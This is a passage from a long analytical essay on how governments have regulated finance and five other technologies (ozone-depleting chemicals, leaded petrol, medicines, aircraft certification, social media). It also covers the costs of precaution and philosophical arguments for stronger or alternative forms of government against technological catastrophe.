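The model shows that a cycle can occur without lobbying, but it doesn't show that lobbying is unimportant, and in Dagher's cases politicians often had money in the boom. The model also implies that politicians should gain votes by restraining a dangerous boom at its height, which history does not obviously support. If the public is extremely optimistic but the true loss is 40%, a competent politician can set the correct limit of $25 and gain votes, because an incompetent one would lose too much by imitating such a strict limit. In Müller's data, regulators facing close elections did the opposite. Born was an appointed official rather than a candidate, but the elected politicians who heard her warning did not see an opportunity in it, which is also some evidence against this implication.

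### Did earlier government policy cause the crises?

Some economists think that the rules themselves, rather than their decay, did much of the damage. Arnold Kling, who had worked at the Federal Reserve and Freddie Mac, made this case in *Not What They Had in Mind* (Kling, 2009), written for the Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets. He breaks the crisis down into bad bets, too much borrowing, the spread of trouble from one firm to another, and a modern form of bank run in which lenders rather than depositors rushed to withdraw their money. He scores the influence of five areas of policy on each of these, and only bank capital rules score very high on all four.

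Kling focuses on how the rules measured risk. Regulators let banks hold less capital against securities that private rating agencies considered safe, a practice that he traces back to the 1930s and that officials extended in January 2002. After that, a bank generally needed $4 of capital for every $100 of ordinary mortgages but only $1.60 for every $100 of top-rated securities made from mortgages, so the same capital could support two and a half times as much in securities. He concludes that regulators shared the bankers' illusions and spread them through the rules, and that the solutions to past crises had prepared the way for this one.

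Kling is right that a regulator's mistake can be worse than a banker's, because every bank has to follow it at once. But the scores are his own judgements, and bank capital rules are a less convincing explanation for what happened at firms that bank regulators did not supervise. The insurer AIG sold protection against mortgage losses without enough capital to pay for them, and the big investment banks relied on short-term loans that lenders could refuse to renew. The 2002 change also loosened capital rules for banks that bought top-rated securities. Barr and Kling could agree about what happened and still disagree about whether better rules are realistic.

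Charles Calomiris and Stephen Haber go further back in *Fragile by Design* (2014). In Dagher's summary, banking rules result from bargains between politicians and bankers. Governments, for example, gave banks monopolies in return for money to fight wars. Both sides gained, and the public got fragile and inefficient banks.

The crash of 1825 supports them. The Bank of England was the only English bank allowed to have many shareholders. Other banks could have no more than six partners, which left them too small to withstand a run. Parliament's main remedy was to let larger banks compete outside London. American states similarly stopped banks from opening branches, which left thousands of small banks dependent on local farmers or a single industry when the Depression began. Barr also lists these restrictions among the causes of the collapse. A correction can therefore mean removing a bad rule,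 and the number of rules is a poor measure of how safe a system is.

Marchionne and colleagues studied the relationship between regulation and banking crises in 138 countries from 1996 to 2017. They scored regulation from 0 to 100 and estimated the chance of a crisis in the following year. Crises were most likely at middling levels of regulation, with a peak at scores of about 30 to 40, and the chance was roughly the same at 0 as at 80. They suggest that when a government begins to free its banks, it exposes them to risk before they have enough different investments to spread it, and that further freedom lets them diversify.

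The result is a reason not to assume that every extra rule makes banks safer, but the scores do not measure safety rules. Marchionne and colleagues subtracted the Heritage Foundation's index of financial freedom from 100, so a country scores highly if its government owns banks, directs credit and keeps out foreign competitors. Afghanistan and North Korea score highest, and they may have few banking crises because they have little private banking. Many reformers want light state interference and high capital requirements, and a country with that combination could have a low score.

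The American figures also fit the pattern poorly. The country's score fell from 30 in the 1990s to 10 in the 2000s, close to the lowest in the sample. That level should have been fairly safe, but the 2008 crisis followed. One crisis can't refute an average, but this was the most damaging one in the period. Marchionne and colleagues' other main result is easier to accept. At any given level of regulation, countries with more effective and less corrupt governments were less likely to have a crisis.

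### Finance and the three tests

Governments have a poor record of restraining finance before a crisis. In Dagher's cases, they seldom tightened the rules during a boom, and when officials tried to, in London in 1825 and in Washington in the 1990s, their opponents responded by removing rules or forbidding new ones. Spain's dynamic provisions show that restraint is possible, at least when an independent central bank can impose it and borrowers hardly notice.

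This verdict may be too harsh, because rules adopted after one crisis, if they last, also restrain finance before the next. The United States had no major banking crisis between the 1930s and the 1980s, and the rules of 1933 may deserve much of the credit. Nobody can count the crashes they averted, and a list of famous crashes omits them. But the quiet decades do not prove that the rules worked, because the post-war economy was growing quickly for many other reasons.

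These governments were best at correcting problems after the harm was done. Nearly all of them rewrote their rules after a serious crash, whichever party was in power, but some acted much faster than others. South Korea passed its reforms within six weeks of turning to the IMF, while Japan let its banks hide their losses for most of a decade.

Some corrections lasted much longer than others. The Bubble Act lasted 105 years and the core of Glass-Steagall 66, and both were repealed during a boom. Congress began to loosen Dodd-Frank after eight years. But the rules that lasted were not always good ones. Well-connected companies had promoted the Bubble Act for their own benefit, and some historians think it delayed Britain's industrial growth. The American cap on interest rates stayed in force so long that it helped ruin the lenders it applied to.

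Some reforms of the 1930s have lasted. Congress introduced deposit insurance as a temporary measure in 1933 and made it permanent two years later. Tens of millions of savers know they benefit from it, so a politician who proposed abolishing it would face immediate opposition. The separation of commercial from investment banking had no such public support. It stopped banks from making money in ways they wanted to, and by 1999 few voters could have said what it protected them from.

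## How five other technologies were regulated

The table covers five technologies outside finance that governments eventually regulated. The lag is the time from the first credible warning to the first lasting rule. It is approximate because people can disagree about which warning was the first credible one.

| Technology | First credible warning | First lasting rule | Lag | What triggered the rule | Has it lasted? |
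|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | 1974, chemists' theory | 1978, US ban on most aerosol uses; 1987, Montreal Protocol | 4 years; 13 years | Consumer alarm; the Antarctic ozone hole | Yes, and governments tightened it |
| Leaded petrol | 1922, US health official | 1973, US limits | 51 years | Catalytic converters, which lead ruins | Yes; the last country ended road use in 2021 |
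| Medicines (thalidomide) | 1960, reports of nerve damage | 1962, US drug amendments | 2 years | Birth defects in Europe | Yes, with faster reviews since 1992 |
| Aircraft that manufacturers help to certify | 2011, US government auditors | 2020, US certification law | 9 years | Two 737 MAX crashes | Mostly, but Congress has relaxed one part |
| Social media | 2008, US state prosecutors | 2022, EU Digital Services Act | 14 years | A series of scandals | Too early to tell; the US has no equivalent |

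### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators, propelled aerosol sprays and cleaned electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. A single chlorine atom could destroy many ozone molecules.

DuPont, an American company and the largest producer of CFCs, promised to stop making them if credible research showed a significant threat. Meanwhile, it asked Congress to wait two or three years and warned that CFC-related industries employed more than 200,000 Americans. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) recounts that customers moved faster than politicians. In 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and other consumer brands followed. Oregon banned CFC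 aerosols, and federal agencies banned most of them nationally in 1978, before anyone had measured a loss of ozone. This precaution was easy to take because people could switch to a different spray or a roll-on.

Then progress stopped. New scientific reports cut the predicted ozone loss from 10–15% to 2–4%, the Reagan administration had little interest in more regulation, and DuPont stopped funding research on substitutes. But in May 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which no model had predicted. The next year, DuPont's own scientists concluded that growing CFC production would significantly deplete ozone, and in September 1986 the company publicly supported international limits.

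DuPont also had commercial reasons to change its mind. CFCs had become a cheap commodity with thin margins, while the substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much and only a few large companies could make them. Customers would hardly notice the higher price. If a $500 refrigerator contains $2 of CFCs, a substitute at ten times the price adds $18 to the refrigerator (less than 4%), but the chemical company's revenue per refrigerator rises from $2 to $20. No customer would pay the extra voluntarily, so the new market depended on governments restricting CFCs.

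Governments still had to agree on how much to restrict it, and Reagan's cabinet was split. The National Security Archive (2024), which publishes declassified records, reports that the State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sought a 50% cut, while Interior Secretary Donald Hodel and his allies questioned the science and opposed going beyond 20%. In May 1987 the president's economic advisers, who had started out sceptical, calculated that a freeze followed by a 20% cut would prevent about 992,900 American deaths. They estimated that the benefits would be roughly 100 times the costs. A further 30% cut would prevent another 78,700 deaths and also seemed worthwhile.

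Officials also expected that, without a treaty, the courts would make the EPA restrict CFCs in the United States alone, which would hurt American companies. In June Reagan approved every option that the State Department and the EPA supported. The White House chose not to publicise the decision, so it was hardly meant to win votes.

In September 1987 about two dozen governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve CFC production by the end of the century. Margaret Thatcher's Britain, home of the chemical company ICI, had been one of the European countries that resisted deep cuts. Thatcher, who had trained as a chemist, later changed course, and in 1990 Britain hosted the London conference where governments agreed to end production by 2000. Rich countries also set up a fund to help poorer ones switch away from CFCs.

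Market-minded governments had therefore acted before they had proof, since measurements that firmly tied chlorine to the ozone hole came out only after they signed the treaty. The hole had already formed, so the treaty was partly a response to existing harm, but most of the deaths it was meant to prevent were still decades away.

DuPont's support is a weak explanation for the treaty's success, because the company was slow to accept an end to CFC production. In 1986 it supported only a cap on production and preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years. In March 1988 its chairman refused a request from three senators to stop making CFCs. NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest* dates the company's reversal to three weeks later, after a scientific panel had found ozone losses over the Northern Hemisphere.

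DuPont also invested in CFC substitutes when it expected regulation and stopped when the threat receded. According to Dialogue Earth, the company had identified a leading substitute, HFC-134a, in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) reports that DuPont spent about $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s, revived the programme in 1986, and spent more than $30 million in 1988 and $45 million in 1989. The prospect of regulation gave companies a reason to develop the substitutes that made a strict treaty affordable.

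Having few producers helped too. Mancur Olson's argument about small groups suggests that half a dozen companies could easily organise, whether to oppose the treaty or, once they expected to profit from it, to carry it out. They pooled their safety testing of the new chemicals. They also shaped the later rules to suit their investments. Falkner describes how American producers invested in HCFCs, which damage ozone less than CFCs do, while ICI moved faster to chlorine-free chemicals. American and European negotiators then took opposite sides on how quickly to phase out HCFCs.

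The controls on ozone-depleting chemicals have lasted, and governments have strengthened them several times. According to the WMO, the United Nations weather agency, countries have phased out more than 99% of the controlled chemicals, and the ozone layer should return to its 1980s condition by mid-century, though recovery over Antarctica will take longer. After scientists detected unexpected emissions of one CFC in 2018 and traced much of them to eastern China, the emissions soon fell again.

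The size of the ozone hole in any one year is weak evidence of how well the treaty is working. WMO (2026) reports that the 2025 hole was among the smallest in decades, but the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, ranks the 2026 hole as the seventh largest since 1979. The Secretariat attributes the difference mainly to an unusually strong ring of cold winds around Antarctica.

### Leaded petrol

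Leaded petrol came from the same company laboratories as CFCs. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, a General Motors engineer who later helped to invent CFCs, found that adding a lead compound to petrol stopped engines from knocking. A scientist at the US Public Health Service warned in October 1922 that lead from exhausts could endanger the public. Leaded petrol went on sale a few months later.

In October 1924 five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died of lead poisoning, some of them after hallucinating. New York City and several other places banned leaded gasoline, and its makers suspended sales while a federal committee investigated. In 1926 the committee reported that it saw no good reason for a ban but called for longer studies. Sales resumed, and for about forty years scientists paid by the industry did most of those studies.

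The first disaster killed workers who handled the concentrated lead compound, and nobody could identify a child injured by exhaust fumes. The disaster therefore made the factories safer but left the public exposed. By the 1960s, independent scientists were finding far more lead in people's bodies than could be natural.

The industry finally split over leaded petrol after the Clean Air Act of 1970 forced carmakers to reduce a different pollutant, smog. They planned to use catalytic converters, which stop working if the fuel contains lead. General Motors, which had helped to create the leaded petrol business, now needed unleaded petrol. In 1973 the EPA also ordered refiners to reduce lead on health grounds. The largest producer of the additive sued, but in 1976 a federal appeals court narrowly upheld the rule, ruling that the agency did not have to wait for proof that people had been harmed.

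The limits on lead in gasoline survived a political shift toward deregulation. The Reagan administration considered relaxing them in 1982 but then tightened them, and in 1985 the EPA ordered a further cut of about 90% after its economists found that the benefits far exceeded the costs. Refiners that did better than the limit could sell credits to those that were struggling to meet it, and this market made the phase-out cheaper. Average lead levels in Americans' blood fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980 alone.

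The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and the European Union did so in 2000. Producers kept selling the lead additive to poorer countries, and in 2010 one producer, Innospec, pleaded guilty to bribing foreign officials to keep buying it. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021, although many small aircraft still use leaded fuel.

The phase-out of leaded gasoline has lasted, but it came late. Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated in 2022 that childhood exposure to lead had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, an average of two to three points each.

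### Medicines

In contrast to leaded petrol, a US official stopped thalidomide before most Americans could buy it. She could do so because a 1938 law required companies to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe before they sold it. Congress passed the law after a medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans in 1937.

Thalidomide was a popular sedative in Europe when an American company, Richardson-Merrell, applied in September 1960 to sell it in the United States. Frances Kelsey, who had just joined the FDA, reviewed the application. Under the 1938 law, the company could start selling the drug after 60 days unless the agency objected. Kelsey found the evidence inadequate and kept asking for more, and each request restarted the 60-day period. British reports that the drug damaged nerves added to her doubts. The company complained repeatedly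 to her superiors.

In November 1961, doctors linked thalidomide to severe malformations in newborn babies. The drug harmed about 10,000 children worldwide. The FDA counted 17 in the United States. Some of their mothers had taken samples that the company had given to doctors under the loose rules for drug testing.

Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug companies since 1959, mainly over prices, and his bill was losing support. In July 1962 the *Washington Post* published Kelsey's story. Congress dropped most of the provisions on prices and passed the rest unanimously in October. From then on, companies had to prove that a drug worked, not only that it was safe, and could not sell it until the FDA had approved it.

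Congress was therefore responding to a disaster that had mostly happened elsewhere, which makes this one of the better examples of learning from other countries. The case also complicates the distinction between restraint in advance and correction after harm, because the 1938 law was a correction that, 22 years later, gave Kelsey the power to act in advance. A licensing system lets an official stop a new product without a new law, which matters in a country where new laws are hard to pass.

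The requirement has lasted for more than sixty years. Patients and doctors encounter it constantly, and established companies have adapted to it. It also keeps out competitors who can't afford the trials, so the companies that once fought it now have some reason to defend it.

### Civil aviation

The aviation industry asked for regulation. Early airlines struggled to attract passengers because people thought flying was dangerous, so aviation leaders supported the Air Commerce Act of 1926, under which the federal government licensed pilots and certified aircraft. Later accidents led to stricter rules. Independent investigators publish the causes of crashes, and regulators then order changes to every aircraft of the same type. The chance of dying on a commercial flight fell by more than 90% between the 1970s and the 2010s.

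Rules were only part of the reason flying became safer, since jet engines and navigation also improved. Aviation also met nearly all the conditions for fixing problems after they cause harm: crashes are public, investigators can usually find the cause, and an airline whose aircraft crash loses customers.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to check every part of a design itself, so it has long authorised some of the manufacturers' employees to do it. In 2005 it created a programme that let a company manage these employees as a group. The Transportation Department's inspector general criticised the FAA's supervision of the programme in 2011. Congress nevertheless encouraged more delegation in 2012 and again in early October 2018.

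Boeing was then selling the 737 MAX, a new version of an old aircraft, with larger engines. It had added software that could push the nose down if a single sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. Boeing left the software out of the pilots' manual. During development Boeing made the software more powerful, but key FAA officials did not know about the change. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, after a faulty sensor set off the software.

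The FAA warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. In a December analysis, the agency estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime of roughly 45 years, or one every three years. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed three months later, killing another 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and the FAA followed on 13 March 2019, after most other regulators.

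In December 2020 Congress passed a law that gave the FAA more control over the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical systems, and protected whistleblowers. The law was a serious correction, but it came after 346 deaths and nine years after the auditors' warning. The earlier safety record probably made the mistake easier, because an agency that has gone years without a disaster can come to believe that manufacturers need less supervision, much as bank regulators believed about banks.

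The reform has mostly held so far. The 2020 law set a deadline after which new aircraft needed a modern system for alerting pilots to faults. In 2022 Congress removed the deadline for two more versions of the 737 MAX in return for other safety improvements. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight, and the FAA limited Boeing's production. By late 2025 the agency had raised the limit and given Boeing back some of its authority to certify finished aircraft.

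### Social media

Social media companies have been protected from the start by Section 230 of the American Communications Decency Act of 1996, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. It also protects services that remove posts in good faith. Congress wanted to reverse a 1995 court decision under which a company that moderated its message boards faced more liability than one that did not moderate.

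This was reasonable for small message boards, but Congress could not have foreseen companies with billions of users and software that chooses what each of them sees. In January 2008 the attorneys general of 49 states, worried about adults who used MySpace to approach children, persuaded the company to sign a set of safety principles. Facebook made a similar agreement that May. Both agreements were negotiated promises that covered one kind of harm. The platforms kept growing, and Facebook had a billion users by the end of 2012.

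Foreign interference in the 2016 US election and the use of Facebook to spread hatred of the Rohingya in Myanmar led to stronger demands for regulation. Germany passed a law on illegal posts in 2017. The EU's Digital Services Act, passed in 2022, went much further by requiring the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Britain passed its Online Safety Act in 2023. In December 2025, the European Commission issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against X.

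In the United States, a bill to make platforms protect children passed the Senate by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House never voted on it before that Congress ended. Technology companies lobbied against the bill, and civil liberties groups feared it would cause platforms to remove lawful speech. The American constitution also makes such rules harder to write than limits on lead.

Scientists disagree about how much social media harms teenagers' mental health, so part of the delay reflects real uncertainty. This is close to Collingridge's control dilemma. In 2004 a legislature could have changed the design of social networks easily but had little idea what to change. By 2022 it had a list of problems, but change was harder because billions of people used the networks every day and companies earned their income from the features that needed changing.

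### What a larger collection of cases adds

The European Environment Agency, an EU body, has published two large collections titled *Late lessons from early warnings*. For the first, *Environmental issue report 22/2001* (2001), the agency asked specialists to date the early warnings about a hazard, trace how people used or ignored them, and describe the costs. Its 14 cases include asbestos, overfishing and mad cow disease. British factory inspectors noticed the damage from asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain didn't ban the last common type until 1999, so the half-century delay over leaded petrol was not exceptional.

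Many of the early warnings in the collection came decades before neoliberal policy spread, which makes it harder to blame delay on that policy alone. The collection also includes CFCs, where judgments of the delay depend on the starting date. The 1987 treaty looks fast to diplomats who count from the ozone hole in 1985, but slow to critics who count from the start of the argument in 1974.

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) added more cases, including leaded petrol, and addressed the first volume's lack of false positives, cases in which a government acted against a danger that turned out not to exist. All 14 of the original cases were what the agency calls false negatives, in which people ignored a real danger. The editors had invited industry representatives to suggest false positives but found no suitable examples.

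Hansen and Tickner searched more thoroughly in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the second volume. They collected 88 cases that critics had called false alarms, many of them from a handful of books that attacked environmental regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had imposed a measure to reduce the suspected risk and later evidence showed with "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk did not exist.

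Only four of the 88 cases qualified as false alarms. One was the American vaccination campaign of 1976, which caused some deaths and was meant to prevent a swine flu epidemic that never came. The others were restrictions on the sweetener saccharin and on irradiated food, and the response to a disease of maize. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks. One was acid rain, which critics had called harmless to American forests but had damaged spruce and fir forests at high altitude. In another third the evidence was still uncertain, and in some of the rest no government had imposed any measure. Hansen and Tickner concluded that fear of false alarms is misplaced.

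The review usefully corrects the critics, who had evidently exaggerated, but it doesn't show that false alarms are rare. Suppose regulators restrict 100 products, of which 50 are harmless, but later research establishes this with high confidence for only ten. Hansen and Tickner's method would find those ten false alarms and miss the other 40. Research on a restricted product may also stop because nobody can sell it. And because the 88 cases were alleged false alarms rather than a sample of regulations, we can't use the figure of four out of 88 to estimate how often regulators are wrong.

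*Late lessons from early warnings*, Maynard's review of the first volume, had already raised a similar problem. Companies may abandon many good drugs because of a worrying result in an early test, and nobody will know whether those drugs would have hurt anyone. Maynard also complained that the volume offered no method for weighing costs against benefits. He noted that its authors clearly feel regulators often get things wrong, but added that "we have no way of knowing how often they 'get things right'".

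### The costs of caution

A rule can do more harm than good even when the danger is real. Such a rule would not count as a false alarm under Hansen and Tickner's definition, but three of the best-known complaints about over-regulation are complaints that a rule did this kind of harm.

In 1973 the Chicago economist Sam Peltzman reported that American companies had introduced about 42 new drugs a year from 1951 to 1962 but only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. He blamed the 1962 amendments to American drug law and argued that patients had lost more than they gained. His critics replied that the decline had started before 1962, that other countries also saw fewer new drugs, and that many of the drugs no longer being introduced would not have worked. But some useful heart drugs did reach American patients years after they reached British patients.

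Delaying a drug can kill people. Suppose a new drug would save 5,000 lives a year, but there is a 2% chance that it has a hidden flaw that would kill 20,000 people. Another year of tests would reveal the flaw. Testing would prevent an expected 400 deaths (2% of 20,000), but delaying a good drug would lead to an expected 4,900 deaths (98% of 5,000). Selling the drug now is clearly better. Yet an official who approves a drug that kills people will face a congressional hearing, while the families of those who died waiting will probably never know that the drug could have helped.

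Voters find the benefits of prevention hard to see, and in this example its harms would be just as hard to see. Elected governments can therefore be too cautious or too careless, depending on which victims are visible. The AIDS epidemic made the victims of delay visible. Patients who knew about experimental drugs protested at the FDA's headquarters in 1988, and the agency gave them earlier access. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to hire more reviewers, and approval times fell sharply. Critics worry that the agency now depends on money from the industry it regulates.

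Nuclear power raises the same issue on a larger scale. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, Germany decided to close its reactors by 2022, and it shut the last three in April 2023. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the closures caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year through air pollution from the coal plants that replaced some of the lost electricity. German voters may reasonably have given more weight to the risk of a rare but enormous accident. But the deaths from coal smoke were predictable, and hardly anyone mentioned them at the time.

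Genetically modified crops are a less certain example. European governments restricted them heavily from the late 1990s, although large scientific reviews have since found no good evidence that the approved crops are more dangerous to eat than other crops. In 2000, scientists announced a rice that supplies vitamin A, but no country approved it for commercial growing until the Philippines did in 2021. A Philippine court revoked the permit in 2024. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills many children, so if the rice works as intended, its opponents bear serious responsibility for delaying it. Regulation explains only part of the delay, because early versions contained too little of the nutrient and breeders had trouble with yields.

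Hansen and Tickner would classify some of these cases as risk–risk trade-offs, in which a measure against one danger increases another. They are right that such measures differ from false alarms. But when a government is deciding what to do, a needless death from coal smoke counts as much as one from radiation, so a fair assessment of precaution has to include both.

### What the successes have in common

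The best clues come from countries that first failed to control a technology and later succeeded, because fewer things differ between those two attempts than between, say, regulating aircraft and regulating petrol.

In 1925, leaded petrol was known to be dangerous, there were only a few producers, and other ways to prevent engine knock, including alcohol, already existed. The United States still let sales resume. By 1973, the new EPA had the power to regulate fuels, independent scientists had ended the industry's control of research, and carmakers needed unleaded fuel. Having an alternative and few producers was evidently not enough to keep leaded petrol off the market, although both helped later.

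DuPont had identified the main substitute for CFCs by 1980, and Reagan was president both when American policy on them stalled and when it revived. In between, the ozone hole gave the public something to fear, and the prospect of court-ordered limits made inaction less attractive to American industry. Militello (2019), in *The Battle of Montreal*, describes the Montreal Protocol as a way for the United States to impose on other countries a level of protection it already enforced at home. International competition usually discourages regulation, but here it gave the United States a reason to want strict rules everywhere.

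In both successes, part of an industry stood to gain from regulation. Maxwell and Briscoe call this a coalition of "the green and the greedy" and recommend that regulators look for companies that a rule would help. They also warn that the ozone case is a poor model for climate change, because the companies that would lose from climate policy are powerful and the benefits are spread thinly.

The thalidomide case had no such coalition. Americans were protected because an official could refuse permission and the law made the company supply the evidence. This arrangement protects people only to the extent that the regulator understands the product. Aviation had the same arrangement, and it failed with the 737 MAX when the FAA relied too heavily on Boeing's own employees and did not learn how the software had changed.

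Social media had almost none of these advantages. No official could refuse permission to launch a social network, no cheap substitute offered the same service without the suspected harms, and few large companies stood to gain from strict rules. Users would also have noticed restrictions immediately. These differences make the slow response of governments less surprising, and the ozone treaty doesn't show that they could have acted just as quickly on social media.

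The corrections that lasted also became easier to keep, because nobody had much to gain by going back once refiners had rebuilt their plants and chemical companies had replaced CFCs. Banks, by contrast, can always profit from borrowing more, so they have a reason to lobby against capital requirements every year. Delegated certification is more like banking, because manufacturers always save time and money when the regulator checks less of their work.

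### How the choice of cases could mislead

Historians mostly study technologies that caused serious harm, so the record underrepresents cases in which regulators restricted a technology before it could do such harm. In 1973, for example, the FAA banned civilian supersonic flights over land because of their noise, three years before Concorde carried its first paying passengers. The ban rarely appears in histories of dangerous technology.

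The bias can also be toward successes. The Montreal Protocol is famous because it succeeded, and people who want other treaties have good reason to keep citing it. Treaties that failed or were never finished get less attention, so a reader could easily overestimate how often countries cooperate. Critics of regulation choose their examples too, and Hansen and Tickner's review found that most of the cases these critics had listed did not qualify as false alarms.

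Four of the five cases also rely mainly on American history. The United States had powerful courts, a large domestic market and the world's leading CFC producer, DuPont. A small country with the same laws could not have put similar pressure on foreign companies.

Regulators also had time to learn from experience with all five technologies. Lead accumulated over decades, the ozone layer thinned gradually, and regulators could ground the 737 MAX after two crashes. These cases, like Runciman's crises, therefore can't show how much delay is safe when it may be impossible to recover from the first failure.

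## Whether other forms of government do better

An elected government's failure to restrain a dangerous technology counts against democracy only if some alternative would have done better. We can compare the records of existing autocracies and democracies, but most of the stronger or wiser governments that philosophers propose have never been tried, so we have to judge them on the arguments.

### The case for stronger rule

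The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue in *Unfit for the Future* (2012) that the problem starts with voters' morals. Their *Moral Hard-Wiring and Moral Enhancement* suggests that morality evolved to help small groups compete for resources, which leaves people badly equipped for problems such as climate change and biological terrorism. Their *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011) adds that harming people is easier than benefiting them, so technological progress is dangerous unless morals improve too. According to a review in Law & Liberty, they think voters in rich democracies will refuse both the lower consumption needed to protect the environment and the loss of privacy needed to stop terrorists. BioEdge's *Are drugs or democracy our bulwark against the apocalypse?* quotes their fear that "democracy will bring history to an end in a different sense", by failing.

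Their remedy is research into moral enhancement, meaning drugs, brain stimulation or genetic changes that would make people behave better. They do not call it a complete solution and also want cultural and social measures. The obvious objection is the title of a blog post by Andersson (2014), *Moral enhancement won't work for the very reason it is claimed to be desirable*. Voters who are too selfish to pay a fuel tax for the sake of people in Bangladesh would have to support a programme designed to make them pay it. They might still support it, because people sometimes bind themselves in advance, for instance by locking money in a pension. But enhancement would also have to reach nearly everyone, and its safety and effectiveness are unproven. The premise that voters are too selfish to protect distant or future people is also too strong, since the Montreal Protocol mostly protects people who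 were children or not yet born when governments signed it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom locates the problem in technology rather than in voters. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Ćirković's *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* quotes Bostrom's explanation for why nobody has drawn one yet: "We have just been lucky." Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological progress will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless the world is governed differently. According to *Civilizational vulnerabilities*, a summary of his article, he defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

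He worries, among other things, that states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law and that nobody can reliably stop states. He therefore thinks a vulnerable world would need much stronger preventive policing and global governance. An example shows why ordinary policing would not be enough. Suppose a new technique lets any of a million biologists make a devastating pathogen, and each independently has a one in a million chance of trying in a given year.

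| Share of attempts that police stop | Chance of a successful attack each year | Chance within 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 90% | 10% | 99% |
| 99% | 1% | 39% |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | 0.5% |

Even police who stopped 99% of attempts would leave a 39% chance of disaster within 50 years. In Bostrom's most extreme illustration, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones that software monitors constantly. He does not claim this would be desirable overall.

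His argument does not support dictatorship, because a parliament could vote for strict control of laboratories. Today's autocracies watch their own citizens but have no more power than democracies to stop a foreign government.

Huemer (2020), in *The Case for Tyranny*, reluctantly reaches a similar conclusion, having previously thought there were no very strong arguments against libertarianism. He observes that technology keeps getting more powerful and cheaper to use, and that people can nearly always use it for harm. He argues that if this continues, one person will eventually be able to destroy everyone, and among eight billion people somebody will want to. He considers controlling only the most dangerous technologies, or building defences, but doubts that anyone could foresee every threat and notes that attack is usually cheaper than defence. The only option he sees left is constant monitoring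 of everyone, especially government officials, and he ends by asking readers for a better idea.

### Tyranny as a risk in itself

One reader replied to Huemer that small groups have historically used the state to ruin whole peoples, so a powerful state is itself an existential risk. Huemer agreed, but said that this did not address the danger from individuals. Both points are right, and which matters more depends on the size of the two risks, which nobody knows. Many people would accept monitoring that cut the 50-year chance of a devastating attack from 39% to 0.5%, even if it created a 20% chance of permanent tyranny. But if the chance of an attack were only 2% to begin with, the same monitoring would clearly not be worth that risk.

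Ćirković argues that repression could also produce more people who want to destroy civilisation. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards kill her father and later invites aliens to invade the earth. A novel is weak evidence, but the effect doesn't have to be large to matter. If surveillance stops half of all attacks but doubles the number of people who attempt one, just as many attacks succeed as before. Surveillance that stops 99% of attacks would still help unless it multiplied the number of attackers a hundredfold.

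Ćirković would rather map possible technologies in advance, so that governments know which lines of research to avoid. Some mapping is surely possible, since weapons scientists already know which experiments worry them. But a complete map would require foresight that Collingridge thought nobody has early in a technology's development, and it would be as useful to an attacker as to a regulator.

### Governments that nobody has tried

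In *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, Porter and Gibbons make a more modest case against democracy. They argue that voters' ignorance and irrationality, and politicians' focus on the next election, are especially harmful when a catastrophe is improbable, distant and hard to understand. They conclude that we should doubt whether democracy always minimises existential risk, and that justice should not require democracy.

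Porter and Gibbons want people to be free to try systems that would protect individual liberties but distribute political power unequally or by lot. In an epistocracy, better-informed citizens would have more power. In a lottocracy, randomly selected citizens would replace elected politicians. Citizens' assemblies already use random selection on a small scale, mostly to give advice. Porter and Gibbons do not favour autocracy. They accept that current democracies outperform current autocracies, but suspect that liberal institutions such as free trade explain more of the difference than elections do.

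Porter and Gibbons's conclusion is modest and hard to reject, since hardly any system is *always* the best at anything. The experiments would be harder to judge, because when catastrophes are rare, a dangerous system can look as successful as a safe one for decades. Porter and Gibbons recognise that systems cannot be tested directly on existential catastrophes, and would judge them by how well they handle complex, long-term problems in general. That could show which systems handle pensions or flood control well, but people would have to assume that the same systems also handle engineered pathogens well.

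The most ambitious defence of existing institutions is Goldstein and Salib's *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026). They argue that markets governed by democracies remain the best system even with transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy as deeply as industrialisation did. They examine whether each of the standard arguments for markets and democracy still holds under those conditions.

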